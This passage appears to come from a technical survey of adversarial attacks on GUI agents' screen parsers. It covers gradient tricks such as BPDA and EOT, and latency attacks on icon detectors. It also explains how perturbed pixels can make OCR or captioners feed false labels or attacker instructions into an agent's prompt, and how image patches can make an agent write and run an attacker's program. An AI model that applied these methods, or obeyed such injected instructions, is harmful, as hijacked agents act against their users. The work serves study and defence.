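The detector's network gives the position of the arrow's box as a continuous number, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel of the screenshot affects it. The IoU is also smooth here, and falls by about 0.011 for each pixel the box moves. Only the list of boxes has a zero gradient, because it changes abruptly at x = 133.3 and is constant on either side. An attacker who wants the box back on the list can therefore minimise the IoU directly.

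### A digit that flips

OCR has the same structure, because CTC decoding usually keeps only the most probable symbol in each frame. Suppose the reading network is looking at the label "Page 8", and one frame covers the digit:

| | Probability of "8" | Probability of "3" | All other symbols | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screenshot | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.04 | Page 8 |
| Perturbed screenshot | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.04 | Page 3 |

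A shift of 0.02 changes the text. A shift of 0.01 would only have produced a tie, and any smaller shift would have left the output unchanged.

The probability of the whole label is smooth, though. If the other frames contribute a factor of 0.90, the probability of "Page 3" rises from 0.423 to 0.441. Its negative logarithm, the loss that developers minimise when they train such a network, falls from 0.86 to 0.82. This loss is a smooth measure of how close the network is to a given text, so an attacker can minimise it too, by changing the pixels instead of the weights.

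This holds only for a fixed crop. If the perturbation also moves the text box, the reading network receives a different strip of pixels, and the gradient does not include the effect of that change.

### Obfuscated gradients

Researchers encountered this problem in image classifiers long before GUI agents were common. Many early defences put a processing step $g$, such as compressing the image or reducing its number of colours, in front of a classifier $f$, so the system computed $f(g(x))$ for an image $x$. These defences looked strong because gradient attacks failed against them.

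Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that most of this strength was not real. They call gradients "obfuscated" when a defence's design makes them useless to an attacker, and describe three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because a step is non-differentiable. Stochastic gradients vary at random because the defence is randomised. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, where the product of many derivatives becomes extremely small or large.

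They tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

By this classification a screen parser shatters gradients, although its developers built it only to help a model point at buttons. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs for defences that are also useful here. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if knowing the weights makes the attack worse, the gradients must be a poor guide. Another is that an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture, so the fault must lie in the search, and the result is little evidence that the model is robust. A third is that random guessing finds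 adversarial images where gradient-based search finds none.

### Running forwards and backwards through different functions

They handle shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A gradient calculation has a forward pass, which computes the output and the loss, and a backward pass, which multiplies the derivatives from the loss back to the input. BPDA uses the real step $g$ in the forward pass and a differentiable approximation of $g$ in the backward pass.

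The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. It suits steps for which $g(x) \approx x$. At a particular image $\hat{x}$, the attacker calculates

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_z L(f(z))\Big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker passes the image through the real step, computes the gradient at the step's output, and applies it to the original image as if the step weren't there.

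Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. A value of 108 rounds to 96, and the classifier's gradient indicates that a higher value would help the attacker. The true derivative of the rounding step is zero, so plain PGD leaves the value at 108. BPDA with a step size of 3 raises it to 111, which still rounds to 96, and then to 114, which rounds to 128. Raising the original value by 6 has therefore raised the classifier's input by 32.

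*PARQ* (2025), a paper on training networks whose weights take only a few values, objects to calling this an approximation. The derivative of a staircase is exactly 0, so replacing it with 1 needs some justification. For an attack, the justification is that PGD takes many steps. Over several stairs, the staircase rises as fast as its input, and a slope of 1 describes that trend correctly. The exact shape of the stand-in may not matter much. Schoenbauer and colleagues proved that, in training, a large class of more elaborate stand-ins for rounding gives nearly the same result as the identity, once the learning rate and starting weights are adjusted to match.

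The forward pass has to use the real step, or the attacker will optimise the image for a different system from the one under attack. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. BPDA usually needs more iterations than ordinary gradient descent because its gradients are approximate.

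BPDA doesn't require the identity. One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every threshold the value exceeded. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ten levels, 0.66 became 1111110000. The attackers' stand-in for the entry with threshold $k/10$ was

$$\min(\max(x - k/10,\, 0),\, 1)$$

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. (Athalye and colleagues write that rounding these numbers down restores the code, but they have to be rounded up.) The stand-in rises smoothly wherever the value is above the threshold, so it has a usable slope. The defence's developers had tested it with their own attack, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. BPDA reduced it to 0% with the same limit on the size of the change, about 8 levels out of 255.

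Attacking a random defence takes one more technique, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker draws many random versions of the step, calculates the gradient for each, and follows the average. Attackers often combine EOT with BPDA, and the combination still works on old defences. *DRIFT* (2025) tested it on Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies a random series of changes to each image. With this defence, four classifiers got 51% to 74% of ordinary images right, but only 5% to 11% under a PGD attack.

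### Why the condition fits resizing but not parsing

According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), the identity is a reasonable stand-in for a step that removes adversarial signals but keeps the main features of the image. Several steps in a GUI agent easily meet this condition. Rounding to whole colour values moves each value by at most half a level. Drawing numbered boxes changes only the pixels they cover. Resizing keeps the picture but changes the number of pixels, so the identity doesn't literally apply, but a smooth resizing function is an excellent stand-in for whichever one the agent uses.

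A parser turns 2,764,800 colour values into a list such as "Save, letter.txt, Settings" with coordinates, so its output can't be approximately equal to the screenshot. The early defences had to preserve the picture because a classifier still had to recognise it, and BPDA exploited that. A parser's text output doesn't have to resemble the screenshot, so the defeat of seven defences in 2018 is weak evidence that BPDA would work through a parser.

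The general form of BPDA remains possible in principle. An attacker could train a network to imitate the parser and use it for the backward pass. But imitation is difficult even for steps that turn one image into another, as Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found with BaRT. They compared several ways of getting gradients through its transforms, on a ten-class set of photographs. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

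| Gradients used by the attacker | All transforms | Differentiable transforms only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Mostly trained stand-ins | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity for every transform | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact gradients where they exist | 25.2 | 26.1 |

The trained stand-ins did worse than ignoring the transforms. One reason is that each stand-in could move information only about 11 pixels in any direction, while cropping and enlarging a 224-by-224-pixel image moves content much further. Errors also accumulate when several stand-ins run in sequence. A parser is harder to approximate for both reasons, because it can move information from anywhere on the screen to any line of a list and does so through half a dozen steps.

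The comparison also shows that a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that this happened with BaRT, whose developers had evaluated it with trained stand-ins.

### Transforms built to defeat BPDA

If BPDA with the identity depends on $g(x) \approx x$, a defender can try to violate that condition. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) does this by adding strong adversarial noise to each image before classification. The noise is computed against a second network and can reach 20% of the brightness range. The classifier was trained on images with such noise, so it still recognises 82.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

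Their results are good evidence that the condition matters. They varied the second network and measured how far the average transformed image was from the original, as the largest change in any colour value on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Second network | Distance from original | Accuracy under BPDA with identity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.005 | 30.6% |
| Trained for 5 rounds | 0.067 | 46.4% |
| Trained for 20 rounds | 0.136 | 62.9% |
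| Trained on adversarial images | 0.272 | 80.5% |

Xiao and Zheng also trained a network to imitate the transform. It worked on the training images but not on new ones, and attacks based on it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The final system's lowest accuracy under any BPDA attack was 80.2%.

But a black-box attack, using images made on an unrelated classifier, reduced accuracy to 78.1%. The difference is small, but it is one of the warning signs on Athalye and colleagues' list. Three years later, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) reduced accuracy to 26.2% on a version of the original design and to 8.6% on a version with newer networks. Its attack averages the gradient over random draws of the transform and adds momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. As the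 formula is written, it takes the gradient with respect to the transformed image, which amounts to using the identity as the stand-in. The condition that Xiao and Zheng had broken apparently helped the attacker but wasn't necessary.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, tried a different transform. They compressed the image, a non-differentiable step, then randomly stretched and squeezed it along a grid, which moved pixels and dropped some. On 100 photographs, BPDA combined with EOT made the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer in only 7% of cases.

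Qiu and colleagues then tested a cruder attack, which uses EOT on the random distortion, ignores the compression, and checks each candidate image against the full system. It succeeded in 40% of cases after 50 rounds and in 90% after 10,000, which took just under 20 hours. The figure of under 7% in their abstract doesn't include this attack. They call it impractical because of the computation it needs, but a day of computing is not much for an image that an attacker could post once and show to many agents. Compressing three times kept the success rate below 50% for all 10,000 rounds, though a better attack might need far fewer rounds.

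*FenceBox* (2020) tests the same random distortion on its own. Fifty rounds of plain BPDA almost never produced the attacker's chosen answer against it, but always did against a defence that only reduced the number of colours. Adding EOT brought accuracy under the distortion below 20%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) breaks all thirteen defences it examines, although their developers had already tested nearly all of them against attacks designed for them.

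### Four ways past a parser

One option for an attacker who faces a parser is to differentiate only as far as the last smooth quantity before a discrete step. This can be a box's confidence, the IoU of two boxes, the probability of a text, or the probability of a caption, which an earlier attack described by Aichberger and colleagues used. The attacker needs the component's weights or a good surrogate, and has to push the quantity well past the threshold, because a box that falls only just below the confidence threshold may return after the slightest change to the screen. The attacker must also hope that the wrong label or missing box leads the vision-language model to the desired action, since the loss doesn't measure that.

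The attacker can also hold the parser's output fixed. In agents with Set-of-Marks, the vision-language model receives the screenshot as well as the list, so the pixels also reach the model without passing through the parser. The attacker runs the parser once, treats the list and the drawn boxes as constants, and applies PGD to the remaining pixels. The gradient is exact as long as the perturbed screenshot produces the same list, and changing pixel values by a few levels often leaves the list unchanged. Aichberger and colleagues' attack works this way. This approach would be impossible against an agent whose model received only the list.

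The attacker can also approximate the discrete step, either with BPDA or by replacing it with a smooth version. Object detection researchers have already built several smooth versions of NMS. *Soft-NMS* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) gradually lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, which also made detectors slightly more accurate. *Differentiable NMS via Sinkhorn Matching for End-to-End Fabric Defect Detection* (2025) replaces NMS so that a fabric inspection system can be trained through it. Some detectors, analysed in *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (2020), learn to propose one box per object and need no NMS. A parser built on one of these would still have to decide which boxes are confident enough to list and write them down as text. Approximation is easier at the agent's output, where *MissClick* (2026) uses the probabilities of each digit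 in a click's coordinates instead of the digits themselves.

The last option is to query the system without using a gradient, repeatedly changing the image and keeping the changes that bring the output closer to the goal. This can work even when the output changes in discrete steps, but the size of each change to the image is then critical. Xiao and Zheng tried to estimate derivatives of their transform by changing single pixels. The estimates vanished when the changes were tiny and fluctuated wildly when they were larger. A parser's output should behave similarly, staying the same over a range of changes and then suddenly including a new box or a different word. Query attacks therefore usually need either a score that changes more gradually than the parser's output or a great many attempts.

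An attack can combine these options because each applies to a single step. Aichberger and colleagues hold the parser's output fixed, replace the resizing function with a differentiable one, and compute exact gradients through the vision-language model.

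## Attacks on the detector, the text reader and the captioner

An attacker can mislead an agent by making one of the neural networks in its screen parser produce the wrong output. Researchers have attacked detectors, text readers and captioners this way. Only the work on text readers and captioners includes tests on agents, so the evidence on detectors is more indirect.

### Defeating non-maximum suppression without differentiating it

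*Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) exploits the fact that NMS deletes only overlapping boxes. The attack shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap, so NMS deletes none of them.

Suppose a detector draws two boxes around the same button, both 40 pixels wide and the same height, with their centres 8 pixels apart horizontally. Their IoU is 32/48, or 0.67, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 deletes one. If the attacker shrinks both boxes to 20 pixels wide, the IoU falls to 12/28, or 0.43, and both survive.

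The main target was YOLOv3, an older relative of OmniParser's detectors, which proposes 10,647 boxes for each image. Minimising the IoU of every pair directly could involve up to 57 million pairs. The cheapest version of the attack only pushes each confidence towards 1 and shrinks each box:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(c_i - 1)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{W H}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are its width and height, and $W$ and $H$ are those of the image. The sum covers the boxes in the attacker's chosen object category. Every term comes directly from the network's output, before NMS, so the attacker can compute an exact gradient.

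The attack raised the share of false detections to 99.9% and reduced the detectors' mean average precision, the usual measure of accuracy, to 0. To attack detectors whose weights they didn't know, Wang and colleagues optimised one image against several popular models at once. They found that 1,561 of 1,696 object detection projects on GitHub used one of seven types of model, often with the same downloaded weights. The attack also worked from a printed poster.

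Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, wanted to slow the detector down while leaving its results mostly intact. A YOLO network does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, but the work of NMS depends on how many boxes pass the confidence threshold. In the worst case no box overlaps another, and NMS compares every box with every other. That takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ boxes, or 44,850 for 300 boxes and about 35 million for 8,400. (The paper calls this growth factorial, but it is quadratic.)

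Their loss has three terms. The first raises the confidence of candidates below the threshold, with no reward for going above it, so the optimisation concentrates on candidates that would still be discarded. The second shrinks the boxes. The third keeps the original detections in place, so that someone watching the detector's output is less likely to notice the attack. This term uses the coordinates of the boxes that NMS keeps, which do have a gradient.

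Shapira and colleagues computed a single perturbation that an attacker could add to any frame from a car's camera. It made detection take 45% longer, while the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a separate video test, the frame rate fell from about 40 per second to about 16. Flooding the detector with more boxes hid more of the real objects. Without the loss term that preserves real objects, 19,200 boxes reached non-maximum suppression (NMS), but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. Random noise of the same strength didn't slow NMS.

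### How serious the delays are

The slowdowns varied considerably with the hardware, and the largest were measured on small devices. *Overload* (2023) reports that detection on a Jetson NX, a compact computer for robots and cameras, took 13 times longer for one YOLOv5 model (from about 16 milliseconds to about 210) and 11 times longer for a smaller one.

*Latency NMS Attacks*, an independent re-test of four attacks including Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and Overload, found a much smaller threat and concluded that the attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form. The re-test used 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version, and perturbations made for one set of driving images failed on another. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines the re-test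 in detail.

On a graphics processor (GPU), the re-test found that the models can't produce enough boxes to delay NMS beyond the 100 to 500 milliseconds that typical applications tolerate. On an ordinary processor, YOLOv5 can pass about 25,000 boxes to NMS, enough for a delay of 2 seconds, but YOLOv8 can pass only about 8,000, which keeps the delay below half a second. Gu and colleagues point out that these conclusions come from timing NMS on artificial boxes and comparing the results with the time available, rather than from running every attack on every platform.

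They also object to the re-test's main defence, which lowers the maximum number of detections the software returns from 300 to 10. Under attack, this cut the number of boxes after NMS from 152–300 to 6–8. But the software applies this maximum after NMS, so NMS does as much work as before. Limiting that work requires a cap on the boxes that enter NMS, and Gu and colleagues found no study that measures how well such a cap works against these attacks.

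Another option is to clean the image before running the detector. The re-test used a purifier, a generative model that redraws the image to remove adversarial noise, and this restored the normal number of boxes for all four attacks on the three models reported. JPEG compression did nearly as well on one YOLOv8 model but left 64 boxes from the Daedalus attack on a newer model. None of these tests used an attack designed to survive the cleaning.

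Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, changed the detector itself through adversarial training. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and then trains it on the attacked images. The attack needs a loss to maximise, and they found that the objectness loss, an ordinary part of YOLO's training loss, works well. It measures how well the detector separates objects from background. Perturbations that maximise it affect the detector in almost the same way as a latency attack, with a similarity between 0.875 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was at most 0.2 for the part of the loss that concerns object types.

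Phantom boxes were easier to create on empty background than on real objects, so the training gives background more weight. On a Jetson Orin NX, the detector processed 43 frames per second under attack after this training, up from 13 before it.

The same study found that a fast GPU doesn't fully solve the problem, because moving data between the GPU and the main processor becomes the bottleneck. This doesn't contradict the re-test, which used longer deadlines of 100 to 500 milliseconds. A car's camera at 30 frames per second leaves only 33 milliseconds for each frame.

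### Nobody seems to have tested this on icon detectors

No published work appears to test NMS attacks on a GUI icon detector. The attacks should carry over fairly directly, because OmniParser uses the same family of models. According to *TargetFinder* (2026), which presents a competing detector, a more recent release of OmniParser replaces the original YOLOv8 with a larger YOLO11 and raises the image size from 640 by 640 pixels to 1280 by 1280. Microsoft publishes the weights, so the attacks' poor transfer between models wouldn't protect an agent that uses the detector unmodified.

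OmniParser's confidence threshold would help the attacker, because its hosted version keeps any box with a confidence above 0.05, whereas Shapira and colleagues had to push each box past 0.25. But its IoU limit of 0.1 is stricter than the 0.45 in their experiments, so boxes must overlap less to survive. Two boxes of equal size with centres 8 pixels apart can both survive at widths up to 21 pixels under the 0.45 limit, but only up to 9 pixels under OmniParser's.

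The larger image size also increases the number of boxes a YOLO11 network proposes, from 8,400 at 640 by 640 to 33,600 at 1280 by 1280. The re-test's reassuring figure for YOLOv8 therefore doesn't apply. However, the attacker would usually control only part of the screen, while the perturbations in the driving experiments covered the whole image.

Even a large slowdown of NMS would probably make little difference to an agent. If a stage normally takes a fraction $f$ of the total time and an attack makes it $A$ times slower, Gu and colleagues calculate the overall slowdown as

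$$1 + f(A - 1)$$

Suppose NMS takes 5 milliseconds in an agent cycle of 5 seconds, so $f$ is 0.001. Making NMS 100 times slower would lengthen the cycle by about 10%, which a user waiting for an agent to fill in a form would hardly notice.

The steps after NMS could take more computation than NMS itself. OmniParser sends every box without text to its captioner and adds every box to the prompt, so thousands of phantom boxes would mean thousands of captions and a very long prompt. A maximum on the number of detections would limit the captioner's work. But a maximum of 10 would also remove most of the interface from a screenshot like the one of Microsoft Word, where the detector found 115 boxes.

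These losses reward a large number of boxes, wherever the boxes are. An attack that uses them could plausibly stop an agent from working, but it gives the attacker no control over which button the agent clicks.

### Making OCR read a different word

Changing what OCR reads offers more control, since the attacker can choose the words. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, did this to the OCR engine Tesseract by minimising its reading network's CTC loss for a text of their own choice:

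$$\min_{x'} \; c \cdot L_{\text{CTC}}(f(x'),\, t') + \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the original image of a line of text, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the reading network and $t'$ the text the attacker wants $f$ to output. The second term keeps the alteration small, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

A text-reading network is harder to fool than an image classifier, because the output must have the right length and the right character in every position. The network also interprets each letter in the context of its neighbours, so a perturbation that turns "include" into "exclude" may fail to turn "internally" into "externally", although both replace "in" with "ex". Pasting in adversarial pictures of single letters didn't work, so the attacker has to optimise the perturbation for the whole word in the line where it will appear.

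Song and Shmatikov looked for pairs of words with similar spellings and opposite meanings. They also altered dates, numbers and addresses in images of Hillary Clinton's emails. A few changed words in Tesseract's output were often enough to make other programs misclassify the text. An agent that relies on OCR has the same weakness, since the model that uses the OCR output receives the wrong text with no indication of the error.

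They assumed complete knowledge of Tesseract, including how it prepares each line before reading it, and they list transfer to other systems as a limitation. Perturbations strong enough to survive printing usually made Tesseract reject the image as noise. An attack on a GUI agent doesn't have to survive printing, because the agent captures the pixels directly from the screen.

### Planting a name on a phone screen

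Yang and colleagues applied the idea to agents in their study of attacks on phones. In MobileAgent, their main target, GPT-4o selects the text to tap, such as an app's name, and a separate OCR system finds that text on the screen and supplies the coordinates. If the name appears in two places, the agent may tap the wrong one.

An attacker can exploit this by publishing an app whose icon contains the name of a popular browser. The attacker can draw the name in ordinary letters, which is simpler, or add a perturbation that OCR reads as the browser's name but a person doesn't.

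The perturbation has to work on two networks, one that locates text and one that reads it. The gradient through the reading network is valid only for a fixed crop, so the attack has to keep the text box where it is. Yang and colleagues therefore start from an icon that contains an ordinary word, which the locating network finds easily, and alternate between minimising two losses:

$$L_{\text{BCE}}\big(f_{\text{loc}}(x'),\, f_{\text{loc}}(x_0)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_{\text{CTC}}\big(f_{\text{read}}(x'),\, y\big)$$

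The screenshot with the ordinary word is $x_0$, the altered screenshot is $x'$ and the name of the browser is $y$. Minimizing the first loss, binary cross-entropy, keeps the locating network's map of the text the same, so the box doesn't move. The second loss changes the reading network's output for the text in the box. The attack never succeeded with only one of the two losses.

This attack requires the weights of both OCR networks. It does not limit how much each pixel inside the icon can change, though the study describes the changes as imperceptible in this setting.

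The study measured success on Android in the Wild, a dataset of recorded phone tasks. Besides app icons, it tested wallpapers that contained the planted name. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Where the name is, and the goal | Visible text, MobileAgent | Perturbation, MobileAgent | Visible text, SeeClick |
|---|---|---|---|
| App icon, agent opens the attacker's app | 35.16 | 38.30 | 2.04 |
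| Wallpaper, agent does what the attacker wants | 68.48 | 46.32 | 10.64 |
| Wallpaper, agent does anything wrong | 72.63 | 47.31 | 29.17 |

The perturbation did about as well as plain letters on icons and clearly worse on wallpapers, but the user is less likely to notice it. Yang and colleagues tried it only on MobileAgent, so all the differences they found between agent designs come from tests with visible text.

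In a smaller test with real phones and a virtual one, drawing the browser's name on an icon succeeded in 83.33% of trials against MobileAgent and in none against AppAgent. Two later variants of MobileAgent, one with long-term memory and one with an extra model that reviews each action, resisted the attack no better than the original. Averaged over the agents, the attack worked in 80% of trials when the fake icon was on the left of the screen and in 40% when it was on the right. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the software lists what it finds, since agents tend to choose the fake icon when it is listed before the real app.

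### Why reading in isolated crops matters

MobileAgent's text reader receives a narrow strip of pixels without its surroundings, so it outputs the same string whether a word appears in the label below an icon, in the icon's picture or in the wallpaper. GPT-4o might be able to tell these apart, but it has already named the app by then and takes no part in searching the screen for that name.

SeeClick, a vision-language model fine-tuned to point at elements, takes the whole screenshot as input, so it can use the surroundings to tell a label from a picture. This probably explains much of its lower rate, but SeeClick is also built on a different model, Qwen-VL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect. A planted name on the wallpaper still disrupted it in 29% of cases.

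AppAgent's model selects a numbered box and also has the phone's own description of the interface, which doesn't change when an attacker draws letters on an icon. This protected AppAgent only against that kind of attack. Attacks that put written instructions addressed to the agent in a product image succeeded against AppAgent every time.

OmniParser falls between MobileAgent and AppAgent. It reads text in isolated crops, and if the text lies inside an icon's box, it may use that text as the icon's label. An app icon with a planted name could therefore enter the list under that name. But the vision-language model receives both the list and the marked screenshot before it chooses, so it could still detect a mismatch between the label and the picture.

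### Captions that carry an attacker's text

A captioner gives the attacker even more freedom, because a captioner can write whole sentences. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studies this in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classified ads site, a shop and a forum. In each of the paper's 200 tasks, an attacker, such as a seller, has a specific goal for another person's agent. The goal may be to make the agent believe something false about a product, such as its colour or price, or to make it take an action, such as adding the product to the cart.

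The attacker controls one picture, which covers less than 5% of the screenshot, and may change each colour value by up to 16 levels out of 256. The agent receives the screenshot together with captions of the images on the page. An open captioner writes these captions, usually on the user's own computer, because they help the agent complete its tasks. The attacker uses PGD to find the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the captioner most likely to write a chosen text $z$ about the picture $x$:

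$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \log P_{\text{captioner}}(z \mid x + \delta)$$

The text an attacker makes the captioner produce doesn't have to resemble a caption. Wu and colleagues got it to write instructions to the agent, and these entered the agent's prompt as if they described a picture.

The adversarial text appeared in 92% of captions. The attacker reached the goal in 31% of tasks when the agent used GPT-4o, and in up to 67% when it used the older GPT-4V. An attacker who could write instructions directly into the page's text succeeded in 40% of tasks against GPT-4o. Through the captioner, an attacker who controlled only a picture had almost as much influence as one who controlled text.

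Wu and colleagues' tasks favoured the attacker, because an agent could already solve them and each one started on the page where the picture was visible. The success rates also depend on models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The 92% figure is less dated because it describes the open captioner and doesn't depend on which model reads the caption.

OmniParser's captioner leaves less room for such text because its 20-token limit is too short for detailed instructions. But a short false label such as "Settings" would fit, and in a numbered list that may be enough for an attack.

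### Attacking through CLIP when the weights are secret

Some agents let GPT-4o write the captions itself or use no captions at all, so the attacker has no weights to work with. Wu and colleagues used CLIP models as surrogates. A CLIP model consists of an image network and a text network, trained so that a picture and a fitting description produce similar vectors. The attack moves the picture's vector towards a false description $z$ and away from a description $z^-$ of what the attacker wants to hide, using four CLIP models at once:

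$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{4} \Big[\cos\big(E_i(x+\delta),\, T_i(z)\big) - \cos\big(E_i(x+\delta),\, T_i(z^-)\big)\Big]$$

$E_i$ and $T_i$ are the image and text networks of the $i$-th model, and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are.

Using a second description and using several CLIP models both made the attack more effective. In a test on single pictures, GPT-4V's caption matched the false description in 71% of cases. This fell to 46% without the second description, and to between 9% and 31% with only one CLIP model. Optimising the picture at a lower resolution also helped. Wu and colleagues suggest that with more pixels the attack fits the CLIP models too closely and transfers less well.

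Against complete agents the attack was weaker. It succeeded in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and in 10% when there were none. A separate experiment with artificial screenshots shows why a picture loses influence on a busy page:

| Size of picture and screenshot, in pixels | No other text about the picture | With text about the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 128 in 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
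| 256 in 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 in 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 in 512 | 55% | 38% |

The attack works best when the picture fills much of the screen and no accurate text contradicts it. Wu and colleagues therefore expect mobile apps to be more vulnerable than ordinary web pages.

The published examples of false descriptions are short and mostly name a different object, colour or scene. This is enough to make an agent choose the wrong product, but it is more limited than the attack on the open captioner, which could insert arbitrary sentences.

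### Tracing the influence from one component to the next

Wu and colleagues draw an agent as a graph to find out where it resists an attack. Each arrow represents an output that one component passes to another. The arrow's weight is the share of runs in which the attacker would succeed if everything after that point followed the output perfectly.

Suppose 80% of captions contain instructions to pursue the attacker's goal, and the agent's model follows half of them. The arrow from the captioner to the model has a weight of 0.8, and the arrow from the model to its actions has a weight of 0.4. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures how much the model resists the attack.

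| Agent with GPT-4o | Attack | Weight of captions | Weight of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open captioner | Gradient through the captioner | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o writes the captions | CLIP | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| No captions | CLIP | – | 0.10 |

The open captioner stopped almost no attacks, and nearly all the resistance came from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wrote the captions, fewer were adversarial, but a larger share of the adversarial ones led to a successful attack. One possible reason is that a false description of an object looks more natural in a caption than an instruction does. The model also receives the altered picture in the screenshot, and the picture may support the false caption.

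Wu and colleagues also tested the captioner attack after adding an evaluator, a model that reviews what the agent has done and can make it try again. When the evaluator received clean captions, the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25%. When both the agent and the evaluator received adversarial captions, the rate rose to 36%, because the evaluator approved more of the attacker's actions and rejected more of the correct ones. Attacking only the evaluator still succeeded 8% of the time.

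Because a weight doesn't depend on later components, a developer can reuse it to judge a new design. Wu and colleagues tried a defence in which GPT-4o describes each picture separately and replaces any caption that disagrees with its description. This reduced the captioner attack's success rate to almost zero. But under the CLIP attack, the same GPT-4o component wrote adversarial captions in 38% of cases. From this, they calculated that an attacker who switched to the CLIP attack could succeed in up to 38% of tasks, but they didn't test it.

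## Attacks that hold the parser fixed or approximate the display

An attacker can leave the screen parser's output unchanged and still hijack an agent by computing the gradient only through the marked screenshot that the vision-language model receives. Aichberger and colleagues used this approach to make malicious image patches. These are pictures, such as part of a wallpaper or a social media post, with a faint perturbation that makes the model write a complete program, which the agent then runs. In their captioner attacks, Wu and colleagues instead gave the agent a goal and left it to work out the steps. Aichberger and colleagues found such indirect attacks less reliable, because a hijacked agent may still fail to write a program that works.

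### Optimising the patch on a marked screenshot

The attacker first runs the parser once on the unaltered screenshot $s$. The parser returns a picture $m$, which contains the numbered boxes and is empty everywhere else, and a list $t$ that describes the elements in text. The agent draws $m$ over $s$ to get the marked screenshot, written $l(s, m)$. From here on the attacker treats $m$ and $t$ as constants and solves

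$$\min_{R,\,\delta}\; L\big(f(p,\, t,\, q(l(s, m) + \delta)),\; y\big)$$

Here $R$ is the region of the screen containing the patch, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $q$ is the resizing step, $p$ is the text from the user and the developer, and $y$ is the program the attacker wants the model $f$ to write. The parser $g$ doesn't appear in this formula, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through it. Aichberger and colleagues replace the resizing step $q$ with a differentiable approximation.

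The solution also has to meet four conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\delta$ is zero outside $R$ and a whole number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ inside it | The attacker controls only the patch and can change each colour value only slightly |
| $m$ is zero inside $R$ | No numbered box touches the patch |
| $g(s + \delta) = g(s) = (m, t)$ | The parser gives the same boxes and the same list with and without the perturbation |
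| $l(s, m) + \delta$ stays between 0 and 255 | The result is still a valid image |

The conditions on the boxes are necessary because the formula adds the perturbation too late. It changes the marked screenshot, but a real attacker can only change the wallpaper or the post, which the agent captures before the parser draws anything. The two images are the same,

$$l(s + \delta,\, m) = l(s, m) + \delta$$

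only if no box covers the patch. Suppose the border of a box crosses the patch and sets one red value to 255. In the formula, a perturbation of −5 lowers that value to 250. On a real screen, the agent draws the border over the perturbed pixel, and the model still receives 255. The list has to stay the same as well, since any change to it changes the model's prompt.

### Why the parser's output stayed the same

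Aichberger and colleagues choose the region first, because searching for the best region and the best perturbation together would be difficult. On the desktop, they put the patch in the centre of the wallpaper and make the perturbation fade towards the corners to make it harder to see. On a social media page, the layout determines where a picture appears, so if the parser finds an element inside the picture, the attacker has to use a different picture.

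Projected gradient descent (PGD) then finds the perturbation. At regular intervals, the attack runs the parser on the perturbed screenshot. If the parser draws a box inside the patch, the attack goes back to the last valid version, adds a little random noise to avoid hitting the same problem again, and continues from there.

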